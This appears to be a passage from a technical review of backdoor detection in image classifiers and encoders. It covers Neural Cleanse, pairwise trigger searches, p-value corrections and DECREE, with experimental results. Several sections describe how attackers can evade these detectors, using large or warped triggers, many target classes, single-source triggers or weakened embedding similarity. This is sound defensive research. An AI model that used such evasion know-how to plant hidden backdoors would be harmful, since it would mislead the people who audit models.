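The rule can't work at all for a model with two classes. Call the norms a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, so both norms are (b − a)/2 away from it, and the MAD is also (b − a)/2. Each class therefore has an index of

1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

whatever the two norms are. A backdoored class with a norm of 1 scores 0.67 even if the other class has a norm of 1,000. (If the norms are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.) Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, also conclude that two classes provide too few values to show what is normal, and they use a statistic that judges each class separately.

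With three classes the rule can flag one, but the result depends heavily on how close together the norms of the two unattacked classes happen to be. Suppose the target class has a norm of 10 and the other two have norms of 60 and 65. The median is 60, the three distances from it are 50, 0 and 5, and the MAD is 5. The target's index is 50/(1.4826 × 5), or 6.7. If the third norm is 90 instead of 65, the MAD rises to 30 and the index falls to 1.1, so the rule misses the backdoor even though the target class is just as easy to reach.

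### Many classes

False alarms are more likely when there are many classes, because each class is another chance for an ordinary norm to fall below the cut-off. The threshold is 2 whether there are 10 classes or 1,283.

In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. Suppose that a clean model's norms follow this distribution and are independent of one another, and that the median and scaled MAD match the true mean and standard deviation. Each class then has a 97.7% chance of not being flagged. The chance that at least one of K classes is flagged is

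1 − 0.977^K

which is about 21% for 10 classes and 63% for 43.

A higher threshold can correct for this. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, a method for detecting backdoors with several target classes, choose the threshold so that the largest of N ordinary values exceeds it only 5% of the time:

threshold = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. Applied to the norms of a clean model, with N as the number of classes, the formula gives these thresholds:

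| Classes | Chance of a false alarm with a threshold of 2 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 65 | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | almost 100% | 3.94 |

The corrected threshold would still flag the traffic-sign example, which had an index of 3.65. But the correction makes real backdoors harder to detect. The target class of the backdoored 1,283-class face recogniser had an index of 3.91, just below the corrected threshold for that model, so it would not have been flagged.

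By this calculation, Wang and colleagues should have seen many false alarms on their clean models, which had 10, 43, 65, 1,283 and 2,622 classes. They saw none, because the smallest norm in every model had an index below 2. We can't conclude much from the three smallest models, since there was about a 7% chance that all three would pass by luck. But under the assumptions above, the 1,283-class model had about a one in seven trillion chance of passing, because the smallest of so many normally distributed values usually lies about 3.3 standard deviations below the median.

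So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for that model, most likely the assumption that the norms are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues note that the norms can't be negative and are distributed asymmetrically, and they cite later work showing that the MAD can be used on asymmetric data. If the norms cluster on the low side and spread out on the high side, few of them will fall far below the median. The classes' norms may also depend on one another, since they all come from the same network.

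This doesn't make a threshold of 2 safe in general. In the backdoored version of the 1,283-class model, the rule flagged 23 unattacked classes along with the real target, not far from the 29 that the normal distribution predicts. The spread of the norms can evidently differ between two models built for the same task.

Later tests on clean models found false alarms. Xiang and colleagues tried four versions of *Neural Cleanse* on 25 clean ten-class models, and the versions flagged from 4% to 28% of the models, depending on the search settings. Xiang, Xiong and Li found that it flagged four of ten clean models with 10 classes but only one of ten with 43 classes, although under the normal distribution more classes should produce more false alarms. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the threshold alone doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. The defender would have to measure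 that rate on clean models of the same kind, but usually doesn't have any.

### Searching pair by pair

Xiang and colleagues designed their own method to account for both the small number of norms and the repeated comparisons. They run one search for every ordered pair of a source class s and a target class t, rather than one per target class. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) such pairs, so 10 classes require 90 searches and 43 classes require 1,806.

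Searching by pairs also helps find triggers that work on only one source class. *Neural Cleanse* looks for a trigger that works on images of all the other classes, so a shortcut from automobiles to trucks may not make that trigger much smaller. Wang and colleagues proposed a pairwise search for this case too, and it detected a backdoor they had planted for a single pair of digits.

For each pair, Xiang and colleagues start with a perturbation of zero and follow the gradient that raises the average probability of class t on images of class s. After each step they add the perturbation to the images, and they stop when the network puts a chosen share of them in class t, 80% in their main experiments. The search has no penalty on size, so they don't have to choose λ. The perturbation tends to stay small because it starts at zero and the search ends as soon as the share is reached. Its size is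 still only an upper estimate of the minimum, and large steps can overshoot.

The model may classify some images of class s as class t without any perturbation because the two classes look alike. Such a pair needs a smaller perturbation, which could cause a false alarm. One version of the method corrects for this by fitting a curve to the perturbation sizes and success rates seen during the search. It uses the curve to estimate how large a perturbation would have caused the initial confusion, then adds that amount to the pair's final perturbation size.

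A ten-class model requires ninety pairwise searches but only ten *Neural Cleanse* searches, though each pairwise search uses images of one class instead of nine. Wang and colleagues expected pairwise searching to multiply the computation by the number of classes, although they thought a divide-and-conquer search could reduce that factor to the logarithm of the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues instead calculated that the total computation is the same if both methods use the same number of images per class and need the same number of rounds. In their test on ten-class models, the pairwise method was faster, at 698 seconds per model compared with 912, because moving images from one class to the target usually takes fewer rounds than moving images from nine.

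### A p-value that counts the comparisons

The pairwise method takes the reciprocal of each perturbation size, so the smallest perturbation gives the largest value. The defender then calculates a p-value, the probability that a clean model would produce a value at least that large. This calculation requires a distribution for the reciprocals of ordinary pairs, called the null distribution. Xiang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long right tail.

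They have to fit this distribution to the model under test, which may contain a backdoor. If the backdoor has a single target class, at most K − 1 pairs can lead there, so they leave out the K − 1 largest reciprocals. For ten classes, that leaves 81 of the 90 values. When they fitted the distribution to all 90 values, the method caught only about half of the backdoored models, compared with at least 92% when they left out the nine largest.

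In a clean model, the largest values are ordinary, so leaving them out creates a problem. If the defender fitted a Gamma distribution to the other 81 as though they were the full set, its tail would be too short and ordinary pairs would look suspicious. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit only the part of the distribution below the excluded values, and use the fitted curve to determine the tail.

Let G(r) be the probability that an ordinary pair has a reciprocal of at most r, and let r_max be the largest reciprocal in the model. If the pairs are independent, the probability that all of them stay at or below r_max is G(r_max) multiplied by itself once for each pair. The p-value is therefore

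p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

They call the model backdoored if p is below 0.05, and they take the pair with the largest reciprocal as the source and target.

If only one ordinary pair in 1,000 would have a reciprocal as large as r_max, then with 90 pairs p is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, and the model passes. If only one in 10,000 would, p falls to 0.009 and the model is flagged. With 43 classes there are 1,806 pairs, so the same one-in-10,000 value gives a p of 0.17.

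*Neural Cleanse* makes no such allowance for the number of classes. Other detectors handle the comparisons in different ways:

- *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calculates a separate p-value for each possible target class, leaving that class's own pairs out of the null distribution. It then corrects again for picking the smallest of these K p-values. If the smallest of ten is 0.005, the corrected value is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 0.049.
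- *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in an AI contest, describes a detector that measures the network's confidence in each class instead of a norm. It leaves out the highest value, fits an exponential distribution to the rest, and flags the model if the p-value of the highest is below 0.08. The team chose this distribution because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones, so 0.08 is better read as a tuned cut-off than as a false-alarm rate.

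The accuracy of a p-value depends on how well the null distribution fits clean models. Xiang and colleagues had no false alarms on their 25 clean ten-class models at the 0.05 threshold, where one or two would be expected. They attribute this to the clean models having fewer large reciprocals than a typical Gamma distribution. But when Xiang, Xiong and Li ran the pairwise test on their own clean models, again aiming for 5% false alarms, it flagged three of the ten with 10 classes and eight of the ten with 43. They point out that some pairs of classes need only a small perturbation even without a backdoor. The exponent in the formula accounts for the number of pairs, but not for pairs that are much closer together than the fitted distribution predicts.

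## Experiments on planted backdoors: how large the gap is

The decision rules just described work only if the target class has a much smaller norm than the other classes. Researchers test this by planting backdoors themselves, so they know the true target class and trigger and can check the search's results against them. They can also train a clean model in the same way for comparison.

Such an experiment shows whether one kind of attack on one kind of model leaves a gap, but not how often real attackers' backdoors would leave one, because attackers may choose triggers, poisoning rates and models that nobody has tested. Experimenters also have to set up the detector without using their knowledge of the attack. Xiang and colleagues write that they kept the attacker's and the defender's information separate for this reason.

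### The first six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested *Neural Cleanse* on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves using the BadNets method, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The square was 4 by 4 pixels for handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), 5 by 5 for a face recogniser with 1,283 people (YouTube Face), and 24 by 24 for one with 65 people (PubFig). In each case the square covered 1% to 2% of the image. They poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, and the triggers worked on more than 97% of test images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

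The other two models came from the inventors of the Trojan attack, which doesn't need the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that excites particular neurons, then uses those neurons to connect the trigger to the target class. Both models recognise 2,622 faces, and each trigger covers 7% of the picture. One trigger is a square (Trojan Square), and the other is a watermark made of text and a symbol (Trojan Watermark).

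The smallest norm had an anomaly index above 3 in all six backdoored models and below 2 in their clean counterparts. In each backdoored model, the class with the smallest norm was the target class.

The threshold of 2 was less precise. Besides the 23 false flags in YouTube Face, it flagged one unattacked class in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a practical problem, because these classes are easier to reach than the rest and their repair method treats every flagged class. But the flags alone don't reliably identify the class the attacker chose.

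Six models are a small sample, but in *Universal Soldier* (2023), Xu, Ersoy and colleagues ran *Neural Cleanse* on 150 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fifty were clean, 50 had a 2 by 2 trigger and 50 had a 3 by 3 trigger, with only 1% of the training data poisoned. The reversed triggers had an average norm of 51.6 in the clean networks, compared with 8.7 and 8.9 in the two backdoored groups. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 45 of the networks with the 2 by 2 trigger, 48 with the 3 by 3 trigger, and none of the clean ones. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) also reports a clear gap when the attack has a single target class, but not when it has several.

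### Planted and reversed triggers compared

The search also produces a reversed trigger, which Wang and colleagues compared with the one in the training data:

| Model | Planted norm | Reversed norm | Reversed as a share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% |
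| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% |

In the four BadNets models, the reversed trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one and looked roughly similar, although some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many weren't white. In the two Trojan models, it appeared in a different part of the picture and looked nothing like the planted one. By Wang and colleagues' figures, it was smaller than the planted trigger by a factor of 11 for the square but only about 6 for the watermark, although they describe both as at least an order of magnitude smaller.

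Neural Cleanse gives two reasons why the recovered trigger is smaller than the original. The network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern may work better. The search also penalises size, so it removes whatever the backdoor doesn't need, as in the linear example, where a grey pixel was enough. A large trigger probably has more pixels that the backdoor doesn't need than a small one, which would fit the PubFig result.

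Wang and colleagues give a different reason for why the Trojan triggers moved. Strengthening particular neurons has side effects on others, so many patterns besides the planted one can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest of them.

One test of whether the planted and reversed triggers use the same backdoor measured the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the planted trigger. In all six models, the reversed trigger made these neurons between 3.5 and 7.3 times as active as clean images did. In the two Trojan models, however, it produced only about half as much activity as the planted trigger. The smaller, reversed trigger seems to use the same backdoor but activate it less strongly.

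Abad and colleagues point out that a model's robustness limits how small a reversed trigger can be. If clean images keep their class under every change smaller than some distance, no trigger smaller than that distance can work.

The search can also return a trigger larger than the planted one. Xu and colleagues' 2 by 2 trigger has a norm of 4, but the reversed triggers averaged 8.7. The search may have stopped too early, or it may have needed more pixels because the planted trigger worked on only 95% of images. That average was still about a sixth of the norm in clean networks. A defender can find the target class without an accurate copy of the trigger, as long as the search errors are small compared with the gap.

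### Faint patterns and single source classes

Wang and colleagues' main tests used visible patches that worked on images of every class. Xiang and colleagues tested their pairwise method on fainter patterns, most of which had only one source class. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and added two kinds of pattern to the images:

- Four random pixels, with one colour value in each changed by about 0.3. The L2 norm was 0.6.
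- A chessboard that brightened every second pixel by about 0.005. The L2 norm was 0.2, and people couldn't see the pattern even on careful inspection.

They chose these norms by trying a range of strengths and taking the weakest that worked reliably.

For each pattern, they trained 25 networks with automobiles as the source class and trucks as the target, adding 1,000 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones. For the chessboard pattern, they trained another 25 networks with all nine non-target classes as sources, using 100 poisoned images from each. The average attack success rate in each group was between 97% and 99%, and average accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the clean networks' 91.5%. The defender had 100 clean images per class.

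The ranges below cover five versions of the pairwise method and four of *Neural Cleanse*.

| Planted backdoor | Pairwise method | *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 92–100% | 36–56% |
| Chessboard, one source class | 92% | 16–64% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 100% | 88–100% |

A detection by the pairwise method counted only if it identified a correct source class as well as the target, a stricter standard than for *Neural Cleanse*, which only had to identify the target.

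With its default settings, *Neural Cleanse* found 16% of the chessboard backdoors with one source class and all of those with nine. The two groups differ mainly in the number of source classes, so it missed backdoors because they had a single source class, not because the pattern was faint. This is expected, since *Neural Cleanse* searches for one trigger that works on images from every class. A faint pattern needs only a small mask. A white pattern with a mask value of 0.01 brightens a mid-grey pixel by 0.005, so a mask for the whole chessboard needs a norm of only about 5.

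Xiang and colleagues also made the single-source chessboard six times as strong, with an L2 norm of 1.2. The perturbations their search found had an average norm of 0.101 for the backdoored pair and 1.243 for the other pairs. The planted trigger was thus about as large as an ordinary pair's perturbation, whereas *Neural Cleanse* assumes it is much smaller. The gap was still twelvefold because the networks also responded to a much fainter copy of the chessboard. The method detected all 25 backdoors. The size of the gap depends on the weakest pattern that still works, which can be much weaker than the one the attacker used.

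Even with only 10 clean images per class, the pairwise search detected more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors. But it failed on triggers that replace a patch of the image, because it looks only for patterns added to the image. To detect these too, Xiang and colleagues searched for a common change in the output of the network's first layer instead of in the pixels. This version detected the patch backdoors, 88% of the four-pixel backdoors and all the chessboard ones, and flagged none of the 25 clean networks.

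### Collateral damage

A backdoor planted for one source class often works on others. Xiang and colleagues added each single-source trigger to test images from the eight classes that were neither the source nor the target. In many networks, a large share of the images from some of these classes were classified as trucks. They call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to these classes' similarity to automobiles, the source class.

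Collateral damage makes it harder to identify the source class. Whenever the pairwise method named the wrong source class, the trigger redirected more than 88% of the images in that class. If a detection only has to name the correct target, the method's detection rate for the single-source chessboard rises from 92% to 100%. A defender therefore can't easily tell whether the attacker planted a backdoor for several classes or for one class with side effects on others.

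Collateral damage is another reason to leave the nine largest reciprocals out of the null distribution, since even a single-source backdoor can make several class pairs unusually easy to cross. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reduce this damage by also training on images from the other classes, with the trigger added but the correct labels kept.

### Image encoders, which have no classes

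Many image systems start with an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, and other people can train classifiers on these embeddings. The encoder has no classes, so there are no per-class norms to compare.

Feng, Tao and colleagues looked for a gap between encoders instead of between classes in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). A backdoored encoder gives nearly the same embedding to every image that carries the trigger, and that embedding is close to the one for a picture or caption the attacker chose. They measured how similar the images' embeddings were with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In one backdoored encoder, the average similarity between different images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same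 trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

Running *Neural Cleanse* on a finished classifier finds such a backdoor only if the classifier has a class for the picture the attacker chose as the target. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor in an encoder, with a photograph of the digit 1 on a house as the target. A house-number classifier built on this encoder had an anomaly index of 2.18, just enough to flag it. Classifiers of everyday objects and of traffic signs built on the same encoder scored 1.23 and 1.49, because they had no class for the digit and so no target class for the trigger to bring closer.

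Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches for the smallest mask and pattern that raise the average similarity of the stamped images above 0.99. It then divides the mask's L1 norm by the largest norm an input can have, so that one threshold works for images of different sizes. If the result is below 0.1, DECREE flags the encoder. It flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones.

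Reversed triggers were again smaller than planted ones, especially when the planted trigger was large. For planted triggers covering 2.4%, 9.8% and 19.1% of the image, the reversed triggers covered 1.2%, 3.7% and 4.9%.

These encoders all had patch triggers, and Feng and colleagues included only encoders on which the attack had worked well. They also tried two attacks that didn't meet these conditions, one with a pattern spread over the whole image and one that redirected fewer than 10% of images. Both gave results of about 0.23, well above the threshold. In another test, they changed the attack to make the embeddings of images with the trigger less similar. This raised the average result from 0.056 to 0.140, enough to escape detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%.

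### The gap in a hidden layer

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, measure the gap in the network's last hidden layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. Let hᵢ be the list of activations for clean image i, and wₖ the weights that turn activations into a score for class k. For each class k, they find the shift s with the smallest L2 norm such that

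(wₖ − wⱼ)·(hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Adding the same shift to every image's activations must give class k at least as high a score as any other class, ignoring the constant terms in the scores. Because the scores are linear in the activations, this problem has a single minimum that standard software can compute, whereas a pixel search gives only an upper estimate. But there may be no change to the pixels that produces this shift, so the method can point to a class without reconstructing a usable trigger.

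Iwahana and colleagues express each class's norm as the number of standard deviations it lies from the mean. They tested six attacks and one clean model on each of three image collections. The attacks included patches, a blended picture and a slight warping of the whole image. All had a single target class and a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Image collection | Clean model, lowest class | Backdoored models, target class | Backdoored models, next-lowest class | Threshold |
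|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | −1.48 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −0.55 to −0.14 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB (43 classes) | −1.52 | −4.65 to −2.66 | −1.52 to −1.25 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | −2.45 | −6.85 to −4.18 | −2.61 to −1.94 | −3.5 |

The target class had the smallest norm in all 18 backdoored models. With ten classes, no value can be lower than −3, so the CIFAR-10 results are close to the largest gap this measure allows. Warping the image gave some of the largest gaps, although a warp doesn't correspond to any small patch of pixels.

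The thresholds are less convincing than the ranking. A threshold of −2.0 would have flagged the clean TinyImageNet model, and Iwahana and colleagues set a different threshold for that collection. A defender without clean models couldn't easily do the same.

### Maps of the target region

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) maps the regions around clean images instead of searching for the smallest perturbation. Each map covers part of the plane through three images in the space of all images, extending well beyond them, and shows the class the network predicts at each point of a 100 by 100 grid. In backdoored networks, the areas belonging to the three images' own classes shrink, and the target class fills much of the surrounding space. In some networks, the target class filled 80% to 90% of the area, averaged over 20 maps.

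Su and colleagues attribute the target region's large size on the maps to the shortcut that the trigger creates. But a large region isn't necessarily close to clean images, and the outer parts of the map are far from any real image. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an adversarial attack needed many more steps to change the network's answer on an image with the trigger than on a clean image. This suggests that images with the trigger lie deep inside the target region, which would help explain its size on the maps. It doesn't show how far clean images are from that region.

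The maps can still help detect backdoors. For each of four image collections, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean models and 140 backdoored ones, using seven attacks. They scored each model by the share of the map belonging to the three images' own classes, and measured how often a randomly chosen backdoored model was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the attacks, the map score's result was 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the collection, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for *Neural Cleanse*.

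Warping attacks were an exception. In a model with a warping backdoor, the three images' own classes took up more of the map than in clean models, so a detector based on shrunken areas would miss the backdoor. The same kind of attack was among the easiest to detect in Iwahana and colleagues' hidden-layer test.

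## Experiments that vary the attack: when the gap closes

The backdoors described so far mostly had small triggers and a single target class. Other experiments change one property of the attack at a time to find out when and why detection fails. Sometimes there is no gap, because the target class needs as large a perturbation as the other classes. In other cases, a small perturbation exists but the search doesn't find it, or the search returns much smaller norms for the target classes but the outlier test doesn't flag them. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) notes that an attacker who knows the test can also weaken it without substantially weakening the backdoor.

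### Trigger size

Wang and colleagues backdoored traffic-sign classifiers (GTSRB) with white-square triggers ranging from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%). The reverse-engineered trigger grew with the planted one. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels (about 19%), the search no longer measured a gap. The target class's norm fell among those of the unattacked classes, and its anomaly index dropped below the detection threshold.

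The planted trigger stops guaranteeing a gap at a much smaller size. In the traffic-sign example used to explain the anomaly index, the median norm was about 64, the number of pixels in an 8 by 8 square. If the models in this experiment were similar, Wang and colleagues could detect a 12 by 12 square (144 pixels) only because the networks responded to a much smaller part of it.

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, tested whether part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. They planted nine backdoors with objects as triggers, including a butterfly, a tennis ball and a pair of sunglasses, and cropped each object to 64% of its original size. The cropped triggers still sent 40% to 96% of test images to the target class, depending on the object. At 36% of the original size, the range was 21% to 73%.

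The trigger's appearance mattered less than its size. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels and still detected the backdoor in all four of their image tasks. In GTSRB, they also detected backdoors whose triggers were triangles or checkerboards.

The largest detectable trigger covered 39% of the image in YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, but only 18% in MNIST, which has ten. The limit depends on how different the clean classes look from one another. A mask that sends every image to an unattacked class has to override the ordinary evidence for all the other classes. The more the classes differ, the more pixels this tends to take, and the larger a trigger can be while still standing out as unusually small.

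Wang and colleagues expect unattacked classes to need larger masks when there are more classes. The results for faces and digits fit this, but the limit for the 43 traffic signs was about 19%, hardly higher than for the ten digits. The number of classes is therefore only a rough guide to how distinct the classes are.

A search for large triggers also has a problem on clean models, because if the patch is as large as the objects in the pictures, the search can draw an object of the target class inside it. To avoid this, Xiang, Miller and colleagues limit their search to squares at most 22% as wide as the image, or less than 5% of its area.

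### Several target classes, each with its own trigger

Wang and colleagues also planted several backdoors in one model, giving each target class a trigger with its own colours. They found these limits:

| Model | Classes | Most target classes detected | Share of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 37% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

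In GTSRB, every target class still had a smaller norm than every unattacked class, even when there were too many targets for the outlier test to work. The reversed triggers also looked like the planted ones. So the search still found the gap, and only the outlier test failed.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the ten classes of a clean model have norms of 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 85, and that a backdoor lowers its target's norm to 10. If the attacker targets the classes with the lowest norms first, the results are as follows:

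| Target classes | Median norm | MAD | Anomaly index of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 0.67 |

With four targets, the smallest unattacked norm is 60, six times the norm of the targets, but no class's index reaches the threshold of 2. The targets lie 52.5 from the median, but as their number grows, they raise the typical distance from it, so 52.5 is no longer unusual. With five targets, the median lies halfway between the two groups, and the index is the same as in a two-class model.

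A defender can get around this by examining the norms and reversed triggers directly. Wang and colleagues suggest inspecting the triggers by hand, or repairing every class without first deciding which ones are backdoored. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, retraining the network with the reversed triggers and correct labels cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. The search had evidently found useful triggers even though no unattacked classes were left for comparison.

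An attacker may not be able to add targets indefinitely. The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could learn a trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images. But in the YouTube Face model, the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than about 200 classes (15.6%) were targets, well below the 375 that the outlier test could handle.

### One trigger with many targets

A single trigger can also send each source class to a different target, as in the *BadNets* experiment that made the network classify every digit as the next one. In that case, the trigger moves only one source class into the class *Neural Cleanse* is testing, so the mask has to move all the others without using the trigger's shortcut. The gap between classes can then disappear, even though each source class still has a shortcut to its target.

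Xiang, Xiong and Li measured the effect with 20 backdoored models for each number of targets. On CIFAR-10, *Neural Cleanse* flagged 55% of the models with one target class, but only 20% to 30% of those with two or more. On GTSRB the rate fell from 85% to between 25% and 35%. The CIFAR-10 result is worse than it looks, because *Neural Cleanse* also flagged four of the ten clean models. It was no more likely to flag a model with several targets than a clean one. (Half of the backdoored models had a large X-shaped pattern added to the image instead of a patch, which may have lowered all these detection rates.)

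Searching each pair of classes separately restores the gap. Even if all ten classes are targets, only ten of the 90 ordered pairs have a backdoor, which leaves 80 for comparison. But some pairs may be close together for other reasons. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a CIFAR-10 network where a 3 by 3 patch sent each class to the next. The outlier test correctly flagged the pair from class 0 to class 1, whose reversed trigger had a size of 3.02. It also flagged the pair from class 8 to class 1, which the attacker had not linked and whose reversed trigger had a size of 7.95.

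Li and colleagues reasoned that if both pairs belonged to the same backdoor, one small trigger should work on images of both source classes. The smallest trigger they found for both had a size of 27.18, much larger than either of the separate ones. This is good evidence that the two pairs don't share a shortcut, but it doesn't show which shortcut the attacker planted. To decide that, they used size again, keeping the pair with the smaller trigger and discarding the other, and their choice was correct in this case.

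A simple outlier test on pairs can also produce many false alarms. Xiang, Xiong and Li tried one on 40 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with between two and ten target classes, and it flagged all 40, along with all ten clean networks. The search had found the backdoored pairs, but the test couldn't distinguish them from clean pairs that needed only a small trigger.

### Several triggers for one class

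Giving one target class several triggers doesn't remove the gap, because any one of them is enough to let a small perturbation reach the class. But the search returns only one trigger for each class. To see what happens to the others, Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares as triggers for the same target in a traffic-sign model, one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre. Each trigger worked on more than 90% of images.

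As they expected, one run of the search found only one of the nine triggers, and repairing the network with that trigger didn't remove all the others. They repeated the search and repair, and after three rounds the success rate of every trigger was below 5%. Three rounds were perhaps enough for nine triggers because the squares differed only in position. Triggers that look different might need more.

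Reese and colleagues list one case where trigger inversion can struggle as several triggers sharing the same target. This is consistent with the traffic-sign result, because a defender can correctly identify the target class without knowing every trigger that leads to it.

### Triggers that work only on some source classes

*Neural Cleanse* often misses a trigger with a single source class, as the chessboard tests showed. The nine backdoors that Xiang, Miller and colleagues planted with everyday objects each had a single source class. They chose objects that look natural in images of that class, such as a rainbow in the sky behind an aeroplane, and it's hard to find an object that looks natural in every class.

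*Neural Cleanse* detected only two of the nine attacks, even though the researchers adjusted its penalty on mask size for each attack to give it the best chance. It found those two because their triggers also worked on many images from classes that the attacker hadn't chosen.

Xiang, Miller and colleagues changed the search in two ways. They searched each pair of source and target classes separately, and they fixed the size of the trigger instead of minimising it. The method works as follows:

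1. Place a square of a given width in the same corner of every image from the source class.
2. Use gradient descent to choose the square's colours so that as many of the images as possible reach the target class, and record the share that do.
3. Repeat this with several widths, from 8% to 22% of the image's width, and take the average of the shares.
4. Flag the model if the average for any pair is above a threshold.

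This method measures the norm gap by comparing the share of images that change class at fixed mask sizes. *Neural Cleanse* instead compares the mask sizes needed to change the class of a fixed share of images. The search is easier here because the mask's position and shape are fixed, so only the colours have to be found.

Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all nine backdoored models from their clean counterparts, and the pair with the highest average was always the one the attacker had used. The method also detected three backdoors that used all nine non-target classes as sources. But that range was chosen after seeing the results, and a defender would have to choose a threshold in advance. The defender also needs enough images, because with ten or fewer per class, a pattern that redirects all of them is much easier to find, even in a clean model.

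Searching in a fixed corner is another possible weakness. It worked in these tests because the attackers had placed the object in different parts of the training images, so the networks recognised it anywhere. In a separate test, Xiang, Miller and colleagues always put the butterfly in the bottom left corner during training. The backdoor then worked on 99.7% of images when the butterfly was in exactly that place, but on only 14.4% when they moved it one pixel to the right. A search in the top left corner could miss such a backdoor, whereas *Neural Cleanse* can put its mask anywhere.

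### Triggers that aren't patches

A defender who searches for a trigger has to assume what kind of change the attacker made, such as replacing pixels or adding a pattern. Yang and colleagues write that such searches work when this assumption is right but may fail when it is wrong. The triggers below do not match what the patch search assumes, for different reasons.

**Image warping.** A warp moves parts of the picture slightly. If p is a pixel's position and d(p) is a small shift that may vary across the picture, the warped image is

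x′(p) = x(p + d(p))

The change at that pixel is x(p + d(p)) − x(p), which depends on the image. In a plain blue sky it is zero, because the neighbouring pixels have the same colour. At the edge of a dark roof, the same shift may turn a blue pixel black. No fixed patch or fixed additive pattern reproduces this change in every image.

**A faint pattern spread over the whole image has a large mask norm**, so here too the gap depends on the chosen norm. One trigger that Li and colleagues used blends a Hello Kitty cartoon into the whole picture at 15% strength. In a 32 by 32 image, the mask is 0.15 at all 1,024 pixels, so its norm is about 154. That is three times the average of 51.6 that Xu and colleagues measured for reversed triggers in clean CIFAR-10 networks. The search may still find a smaller pattern that sets off the backdoor, but the planted trigger's size doesn't guarantee that it will.

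**Triggers that differ from image to image.** Some attackers use a program that makes a new, nearly invisible pattern for each image. A pattern made for one image doesn't have to work on others, so a search for one fixed change that works on most images can succeed only if the network has also learned to respond to something the patterns have in common.

A patch search can fail for these reasons, but such backdoors may still leave a gap in some measure. Li and colleagues searched for small patterns added to the image in CIFAR-10 networks with warping backdoors. The reversed triggers were small for both backdoored and clean pairs, so the backdoored pairs stood out less than with other attacks. The difference was still large enough for the outlier test to find all the backdoored pairs after Li and colleagues lowered its threshold from 7 to 3. But they knew that these networks had warping backdoors.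 A defender who doesn't know the kind of attack can't tell which threshold to use, and the lower one may cause false alarms on other models.

One solution is to search for a change to an internal layer instead of to the pixels. A trigger that changes each image's pixels differently may still have a similar effect on a later layer, so a fixed change to that layer may imitate the trigger when no fixed patch can. Iwahana and colleagues found their large gaps for warping backdoors by searching in the last hidden layer. Xiang, Xiong and Li also searched in an internal layer for warped and blended triggers. Their detector flagged 90% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that had blended triggers and two to ten target classes.

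In another test, the detector flagged all ten networks with triggers that differed from image to image. It flagged six of ten networks with clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. The detector also uses information other than trigger size, so these rates don't show how well size alone would do.

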